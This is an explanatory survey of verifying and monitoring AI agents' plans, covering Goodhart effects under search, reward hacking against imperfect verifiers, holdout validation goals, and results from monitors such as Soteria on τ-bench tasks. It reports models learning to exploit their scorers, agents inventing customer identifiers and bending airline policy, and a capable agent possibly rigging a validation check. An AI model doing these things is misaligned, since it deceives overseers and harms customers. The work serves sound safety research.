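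## Does searching under a check produce plans that exploit it?

A gap in the approved goal or the planner's model does no harm until the agent proposes a plan that exploits it. Such plans may be rare among the agent's first proposals, but joint search considers many plans and keeps the best-scoring one that passes the check. If a harmful plan passes and scores well, a wider search is more likely to select it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once someone optimises for it.

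### Criteria that judge plans and criteria that produce them

In an online discussion about whether an AI has to know human values to be safe, one participant proposed an AI that takes an action only if it passes several learned tests. For example, the action should match the descriptions "I'm causing destruction" and "the supervisor wouldn't like this" by less than 1% each. If no action passes, the AI does nothing, so people have to keep it away from jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car.

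An AI whose plans must pass strict tests might never act, so the proposal lets it consult a supervisor about a doubtful plan. The AI could then word its question to get a favorable answer. To prevent this, it would send the supervisor a record of its internal state instead of a written question. The supervisor would study the record and adjust the AI's motivation if the plan seemed acceptable.

Another participant objected to the tests themselves. Suppose an optimiser starts from random plans and looks for the nearest ones that meet handwritten criteria. Most random plans fail, and the smallest change that makes one pass may affect only what the criteria measure. The search would therefore find plans that meet the written criteria but violate unstated ones. The participant concluded that such criteria are useful only if the AI gets its ideas from somewhere else, and asked where.

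A critic in a related discussion imagined an AI that makes an ordinary explanatory video whose colour scheme happens to hypnotise the one person it has to convince. The video and its effect both look normal, so the video would pass tests of either.

A classical planner does what the objector warns against, since it builds its plans directly from a handwritten goal, but not every plan it builds is harmful. In the disk example, archiving and publishing both reach the goal in two steps, and a planner may return either. The danger depends on how many harmful plans pass the check and which passing plans the search tends to return.

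### How the risk grows with the search

In a hypothetical example, one candidate plan in 1,000 passes the check but is harmful, one in 10 passes and is fine, and the rest fail. Out of 1,000 candidates, 101 pass on average, and one of those is harmful, so a passing plan picked at random is harmful about 1% of the time.

Now let the agent draw N independent candidates and run the passing plan with the highest learned score. If the score ranks harmful passing plans above all the fine ones, the agent runs a harmful plan whenever the sample contains one:

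P = 1 − 0.999ᴺ

If the score ranks them last, the agent runs one only when the sample contains a harmful passing plan and no fine one:

P = 0.9ᴺ − 0.899ᴺ

The table shows the chance of running a harmful plan. In the middle column, the score has nothing to do with harm.

| Candidates | Harmful plans ranked first | Score unrelated to harm | Harmful plans ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
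| 10 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | practically 0 |

Every column uses the same check and the same candidates. Widening the search makes the agent safer when the score ranks harmful plans last, because a large sample nearly always includes a harmless plan, but it makes harm likely when the score ranks harmful plans first.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula that explains why the middle column levels off. The chance of a correct final answer is the chance that the check accepts something, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More candidates raise the first number towards 1 but leave the second unchanged, at 99% here. Rechecking the same plan doesn't help much either, because repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, and a plan validator will return the same result each time.

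With real learned scores, results can also level off as search increases. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), LLMs answered the same problems many times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95%, but majority voting and a reward model stopped getting better at picking answers at around 100 samples. Sampling beyond that point did not make the results much worse.

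Even if a score ranks most harmful plans low, the risk of choosing one grows as the search widens. If the score puts one in ten of the harmful plans that pass the check at the top and the rest at the bottom, the risk is 9.5% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with 10,000. A check that let through a tenth as many harmful plans would have the same effect. In this case, making either the score or the check ten times better allows a search of ten times as many candidates at the same risk. A planner that compares every plan in its model doesn't get this protection, because it will find a harmful plan if one passes and scores highest.

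The combination therefore protects people to the extent that the score and the check fail on different plans. With the disk agent's improved scores, for example, the low score for publishing made up for the gap in the check, and the check rejected the deletion, which still scored well.

### Plans that pass only after many attempts

The invented case gives every task the same odds, but some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent fails again and again and then produces something that passes, the check has probably made a mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong:

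Ψ = (1 − α)ε / ρ

Here α is the share of the model's answers that are correct, ε is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ is the share of all answers that it accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

| Model's answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| none | 100% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. In the paper's measurements, too, a larger share of the answers that passed were wrong when the model had needed more attempts, and LLM judges underestimated the problem.

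For a sound plan validator, ε comes from what the goal and the model leave out. If the private store is offline, the only plan the disk agent can find that passes the check is to publish the file and then delete it. An agent that stops after three failed plans leaves the disk full, while one that keeps proposing plans will eventually leak the file.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) works out how many attempts are worthwhile with an imperfect verifier. Later attempts go mostly to the hard problems, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was never more than three. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was zero for almost all the models, meaning it was better not to use them. Those models are now old and the figures will have changed,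 but when an agent can take irreversible actions, a mistake can still do much more harm than a success does good.

### What happens when training uses the check

Training an agent on a check's verdicts is also a search, because each round makes the agent more likely to repeat plans that passed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites research reporting that recent language models have learned to exploit the programs that score them.

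In principle, training need not make the problem worse than filtering does. If training raised the probability of every passing plan by the same factor, the agent in the invented case would end up proposing only plans that pass, and about 1% of them would still be harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* examines this prediction that a trained model only inherits the verifier's mistakes. In practice, the same network learns from many tasks at once, so training repeatedly reinforces a trick that works on many of them.

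The experiments fit that explanation. In three training set-ups, exploitation was greater when a mistake applied more widely, at every learning rate for which training converged. This effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model. Whether exploitation grew or shrank during training also depended on the learning rate.

Errors in a planner's model tend to affect many tasks, so an agent trained on thousands of tasks with private files could learn a general habit of publishing such files.

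*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the experiment closest to a symbolic check. The researchers turned written policy rules into programs that calculate an exact reward for each outcome and for the steps leading to it. They made seven faulty verifiers, each with an error in one stage of the calculation, and compared training on these with training on the exact reward.

One faulty verifier, the "sufficiency proxy", lowered the true reward in every replication run, and significantly in most. Another overly permissive verifier did even more damage. Rewards based only on the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps, which left nothing more to learn. Designers who train agents on a validator's verdicts should therefore worry most about the plans it wrongly accepts.

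Learned verifiers also make errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and science questions, with an LLM judging which criteria on a list each answer met. The researchers compared possible verifiers with the majority vote of a separate panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%, so the researchers used them as the weak and strong verifiers in training.

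The strong verifier's rewards stayed close to the panel's, which suggests that the model really was improving. But the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training in medicine, and 19–28% in science. The share of mistakes did not rise as training continued. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 8% disagreement before training, which also covers criteria the verifier had rejected. Still, a designer who knew only that the verifier was 92% accurate would probably have expected fewer mistakes.

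### Correcting for errors and auditing plans

If a verifier makes random mistakes at known rates, a formula can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write ρ₀ for the rate at which it accepts wrong answers and ρ₁ for the rate at which it rejects correct ones. For a verdict r of 1 or 0, the standard correction is:

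corrected reward = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correcting the reward for these error rates gives an accepted answer about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Wrong answers then average 0 and correct ones average 1, as they would with a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues report that this correction and a second one both improved training, with both artificial and real verifier errors.

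The correction works only if the validator's mistakes are random. A validator with no fact for privacy always accepts the plan to publish, so that plan would earn 1.29 every time, and training would favour it as strongly as a good plan. To correct this error, the designer needs information from outside the validator.

Audits can reduce exploitation of an imperfect check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when training against a fixed, imperfect verifier raises the reward but makes the answers less correct. Its remedy is to add reliable judgements of a selection of the answers and use them to adjust the training. In contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one decision at a time, the remedy reduced the exploitation that occurred without it and increased correctness. For a planning agent, people could audit some of the plans that the validator passed. Plans that passed after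 many failures should get extra attention because mistakes are likely to be concentrated among them.

### Should the agent see the verdicts?

An agent that never receives the check's results cannot learn from them which harmful plans pass. It may still propose a harmful plan that passes, but only because its preferences happen to match a gap in the check. That can happen often if the people who wrote the goal and the people who trained the score overlooked the same danger.

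An agent learns a little about the check when it receives errors while working on a task, as in LLM-Modulo. It learns how to get one plan accepted, but it usually has only 10 or 15 rounds and its network does not change. Training on the check's verdicts teaches it far more, because it receives many thousands of them and keeps what it learns.

Both Verma and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found that such training also makes agents propose valid plans far more often. But the same kind of program gave the feedback and graded the results, so a plan that exploited a gap in the program's model would have counted as a success. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the agents learned to exploit such gaps.

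A designer can get most of the benefit by using two checks. The agent trains against the first, while the second runs only before execution and its results are never used for training. The second check is useful only if its gaps differ from the first's, so different people should write its model and goal, and they should not start from a copy of the first model because they would copy its omissions too. The agent should not be able to read the second check's code. The designer should also count how often the second check rejects plans that the first one passed. If that number rises during training, the agent may be learning to exploit the first check.

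### Holding back part of the goal

Gillen proposed a similar separation within the goal in a 2025 post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. The idea comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data by memorising oddities. Engineers detect this by testing the model on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. A plan that exploits a loophole resembles such a model, so Gillen suggests likewise keeping part of the goal out of planning.

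First, people describe what they want in more ways than seem necessary, including the outcome, the kind of plan they expect and the later consequences. Then they split the description into a target goal, which the planner receives, and a validation goal, which it doesn't. If the finished plan also meets the validation goal, that is good evidence that it does what people want, because the search didn't select for meeting that goal. If the plan fails the validation goal, the target goal is unsafe and people need to rework it.

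One of Gillen's examples is a request for coffee. The target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The validation goal includes normal use of energy and water, no loud noises, and the same number of people in the house. A plan that involves kidnapping a barista would meet the target goal but fail validation.

In the disk example, the owner could give the planner {backed-up, space-free} and hold back private. If the resulting plan publishes the file, it fails validation, and the owner learns that the target goal has a gap. Including private in the target goal would have prevented that leak directly. Holding it back makes sense only if the owner suspects other gaps, because a planner whose plan violates one unstated wish may well violate others. Like the validator, this method works only for facts in the model.

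Gillen points out several weaknesses. People have to write both the target goal and the validation goal with great care. If they keep adjusting the target goal until a plan passes, they are in effect training on the validation goal, so passing it is no longer independent evidence. The same happens if the agent retries after each failed validation. If one harmful plan in 20 also meets the validation goal, 20 harmful attempts have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A failed validation should therefore stop the agent, though it can safely retry after an ordinary planning error.

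The main weakness is that a clever planner that knows about the check would look for ways around it. A classical planner cannot do this, because it searches only the model and the goal it receives, but a capable learned agent might guess that somebody will test its plan.

For such agents, Gillen suggests changing the overall goal to "g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down", where g is the target goal. To find out which applies, the agent works out what plan it would make for g alone and tests whether that plan meets the validation goal, q. Gillen would also make the agent prefer shutting down, so that if it could rig the test, it would do so in favour of shutting down.

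This version depends on two difficult conditions. The agent has to treat "g is correctly specified" as a fact it can discover but not influence, like a fact about the past, and Gillen concedes that building such a belief into an advanced AI could be very hard. The agent must also plan for g without any hint that the planning is part of a test. One commenter doubted that the agent could have accurate beliefs and still see the result as beyond its influence. Gillen answered that the agent would know it could rig the test but would not want to, much as a patient who needs a diagnosis does not tamper with a medical test. The commenter replied that true information about the validation is useful only to an agent that already wants what people want.

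Another objection is that the method would block good ideas along with bad ones, because a surprising solution and an exploited loophole can look the same until people decide whether they like the result. Gillen answers that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, so the validation goal should contain only what people actually want. The coffee example does not always follow that rule, because it also requires the agent to use the kitchen kettle. A plan to accept a fresh cup from a neighbour would therefore fail, even if the user would have been happy to drink it.

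## Can a checked agent still finish its tasks?

A designer who adds a check needs to know how often the agent still finishes its tasks, and how often it finishes them without breaking a rule.

### Safe success rate

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two questions in one number. For task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the task correctly and 0 if it didn't. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 if it broke none. Over n tasks, the safe success rate is:

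SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

The ordinary success rate is the average of Rᵢ alone. Subtracting the safe success rate from it gives the unsafe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule.

A check's blocking rate, the share of unsafe actions it blocks, is a poor guide to the agent's safe success rate. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and proposes ten unsafe actions in each, and the check blocks 940 of the 1,000. The blocking rate is 94% in every row of this invented table.

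| Tasks in which an unsafe action got through | Other tasks the agent finished | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47 of 94 | 47% |
| 60 | 20 of 40 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 of 94 | 4% |

The 60 missed actions lower the rate most when each falls in a different task, because a single violation disqualifies a task. Even if they all fall in six tasks, the rate can be very low if the agent gives up after a refusal or was poor at the tasks to begin with.

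### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues measured this rate on τ-bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A task succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before changing anything, get explicit consent for irreversible transactions, and never make up an identifier such as a user number.

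The LLM's tool calls run immediately in the unchecked design, while in the checked design the same LLM also plans each step and reviews each proposed action against the rules. The check is therefore learned and covers one action at a time. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal runs anyway, but this happened in under 1.5% of the runs with a verifier and barely affected the results.

With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls. Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings.

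| Model and tasks | Success, unchecked | Success, checked | Safe success, unchecked | Safe success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates to the fact that the verifier can detect a forbidden action, but the agent often can't find a permitted way to finish. They also found that most violations involved made-up identifiers. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent got full marks for the task.

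Dantas and colleagues summarize the finding as enforcement reducing the safe success rate, and suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. The original figures don't support that reading. The safe success rate was close to zero without the verifier and never fell when the verifier was added. The John Doe lookup came from a run with no verifier, so the agent can't have been working around a block. Across all runs with a verifier, agents failed most of their tasks whether or not they were blocked, succeeding in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error and 21.3% of runs with neither.

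The low rates may also stem from the verifier's instructions, which require it to approve any tool that searches for data. The customer lookup is given as an example, so a lookup with an invented name passes. This may explain how the verifier could block 94% of rule-breaking calls while 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, checked and unchecked together, contained a made-up identifier. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. Shrestha and colleagues' tool-using agent has a similar rule, which requires its LLM to cite a source for each input.

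The effect on token use is clearer. The checked design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked one, although the planning step accounted for some of the increase.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest of four grades on GRADE, a scale from medical research. This grade means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They subtract one grade because the study used a single configuration and gave no confidence intervals for its headline figures, one because simulated customer service is a narrow setting, and one because nobody has replicated the result.

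Their survey also contains evidence that checking one action at a time doesn't always lower task completion. Agent-C restricts the LLM while it writes a tool call, so that it produces only a permitted call. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. VerAct's symbolic verifier also combined a high success rate with no violations.

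### Warnings and halts in the household

Checking had a drawback in a study of simulated household agents. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested the monitor that gave early warnings in driving tests. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then uses how often each combination of facts followed another in recorded runs to calculate the chance that the current run will stay safe. If the chance is 0.86 and the designer requires 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, but the agent can ignore the warning.

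These warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. The strictest version, which halts the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. Dantas and colleagues report 80.4% as the completion rate itself, which overstates the result. If the unmonitored agent finished 60 tasks in 100, the monitored one would finish about 48. The two percentages can't be combined into a rate of safe completion, because the agent may have behaved unsafely in some of the tasks it completed. The survey rates this evidence "Very Low" as well.

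False alarms also interrupt harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but flagged 29.3% of the benign runs.

### How Soteria checks a whole plan

Checking only single actions can also let an agent reach a dead end. Suppose a shop allows only one change to each order, and a customer wants a different size and a different colour. If the agent changes the size first, it breaks no rule, but it can no longer change the colour. Checking the whole plan could find this problem in time for the agent to put both changes into one request.

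*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whole plans for agents that use software tools. An LLM writes each plan as a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart whose points are stages of the task and whose arrows are steps, such as tool calls. A guard is a condition that must hold before the agent can follow an arrow. A plan to cancel a flight might look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, cancel if 24 hours or less have passed, and otherwise decline. Unlike a classical plan, which is a fixed list of actions, the flowchart can branch on information that the agent doesn't have yet.

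Before the agent calls any tool, a program tries to prove three things about the plan. Write K(s) for everything known at stage s.

- **Tool contracts:** each tool has a precondition P, and a call under guard g is acceptable only if K(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. A payment tool might require a positive amount.
- **Progress:** every stage must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must hold, so K(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The agent then can't get stuck halfway.
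- **Policy compliance:** every route through the flowchart must obey the company's rules. One airline rule is that before any cancellation, the agent must have confirmed that no flight on the same reservation has been flown.

The cancellation plan above never checks for flown flights, so it fails before the agent acts on the reservation. The LLM then receives the rule that failed and can repair the plan up to eight times.

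Dafny, a tool for verifying that software meets its specification, does the proving. Unlike a classical planner, it doesn't search for a plan. It also has no approved goal for the customer's request, so it relies on the LLM to understand what the customer wants.

Long plans are hard to get right, so the LLM can assemble them from sub-plans that have already passed, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes completely, the agent uses the one that passed the most checks, with warnings about the rules Dafny couldn't prove.

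A monitor then checks every tool call just before it runs and blocks any call that, combined with the earlier calls, would break a rule. The agent sees the reason and the remaining steps in its plan, and can follow another branch. If the plan has no suitable branch, the agent has to improvise. Blocking can't enforce a rule that requires a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, so the plan check looks for that step in advance and the monitor checks for it again at the end.

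### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminals from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with an unchecked agent, an LLM judge and two rule-based monitors. The figures are safe success rates, the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the task and breaks no rule. Each cell gives the best competitor's rate, then Soteria's.

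| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Soteria's runs followed every rule with all four models, while no competitor exceeded 93% compliance in any setting.

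That perfect score means less than it seems to, because the monitor enforces the same rules used for scoring. An LLM drafted the rules from the policy documents, and the researchers then checked them by hand, clause by clause. This was a sensible precaution, since LLM translations often miss the intended meaning. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The rules as printed still have gaps. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas require the payment to be one of these amounts and the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but they don't require the amount to match what happened, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay and still score 100%. In one unchecked run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The policy doesn't permit this workaround,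 according to He and colleagues, but none of their 24 airline rules forbids it.

Counting completed tasks whether or not the agent followed the rules is a fairer comparison, because it uses the benchmarks' own scoring. On airline and retail tasks, Soteria completed more than every competitor in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% unchecked, and Haiku also did worse with Soteria. Soteria leads on Toolathlon when runs that break the rules are disqualified, but much of that lead comes from disqualifying runs for lapses such as not reading a file back, which is careless but often harmless.

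A plan can help an agent even if nobody verifies it. In 23 retail tasks that called for a change to the database, the unchecked Opus handed the customer to a human. In one of them it had already looked up everything it needed. A written plan tells it which change to make. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one by one on the airline tasks, with these safe success rates in per cent:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
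|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 | 32 |
| Plan verified by Dafny | 46 | 32 |
| With ready-made sub-plans | 50 | 38 |
| With the monitor | 60 | 62 |

Verifying the plan added two points for one model and nothing for the other. The monitor added far more, and it didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. But the experiment didn't include a version with the monitor but without a plan, so it can't separate the value of blocking from the value of having a plan to return to after a block.

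The closest alternative to Soteria is AgentSpec, a monitor that received the same rules in its own format. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in those runs and eight in the main test, so its lead with this model in the main test may depend on the extra retries.

### What checking costs

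On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per task as the unchecked agent, because the LLM wrote a new plan after each message from the customer. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cost less than the unchecked agent on them with every model, because the checked agent wasted fewer steps.

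Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and nearly 8 seconds in the slowest cases. The monitor's own computing time is negligible, as it was for the small rule checker in SAGE. Delays are difficult to compare outside Soteria, since Dantas and colleagues found that only one of six enforcement systems reported its delay in milliseconds.

Human labour is harder to compare. Across all their benchmarks, He and colleagues produced 98 rules, spending a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading policies and checking the LLM's drafts. The household monitor that Wang and colleagues built needed about 200 lines of code and a collection of recorded runs. In both cases the work can serve many tasks in the same setting, but somebody has to repeat it for a new setting.

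An evaluation should count refused tasks separately, because some refusals are correct. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The database showed an older booking that didn't qualify, so the verifier blocked the refund and the agent passed the customer to a human. τ-bench rightly counted this as a success.

A very cautious agent can look more useful than it is, because a scorer that mainly checks the final database may reward an agent that did nothing useful. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 33 of them, the official checker accepted at least one run that was nearly right but still wrong. On some others, it couldn't distinguish a correct run from one that did nothing.

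### A comparison that would settle the question

To test whether checking whole plans prevents any loss in task completion caused by blocking single actions, researchers would need to compare four versions of one agent on the same tasks, with the same rules and number of retries. One version would run unchecked, one with only a monitor, one with a monitor and an unverified plan, and one with a monitor and a verified plan.

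| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Monitor only against unchecked | The loss, if any, from blocking single actions |
| Monitor with unverified plan against monitor only | The help that any plan gives after a block |
| Monitor with verified plan against monitor with unverified plan | The help that comes from proving the plan |

Proving a plan is worth the effort if the monitor alone lowers task completion and only the verified plan restores it. If an unverified plan does equally well, designers could skip the proof and keep the monitor. The tasks should include dead ends, such as the order that can be changed only once, because looking ahead should matter most there.

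People who haven't seen the monitor's rules should write the scoring rules, and they should read a sample of the runs for harm that neither set of rules covers. The test also has to be large, because reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 tasks per version if each version gets its own tasks. With 50 tasks, a gap that size could easily be chance.
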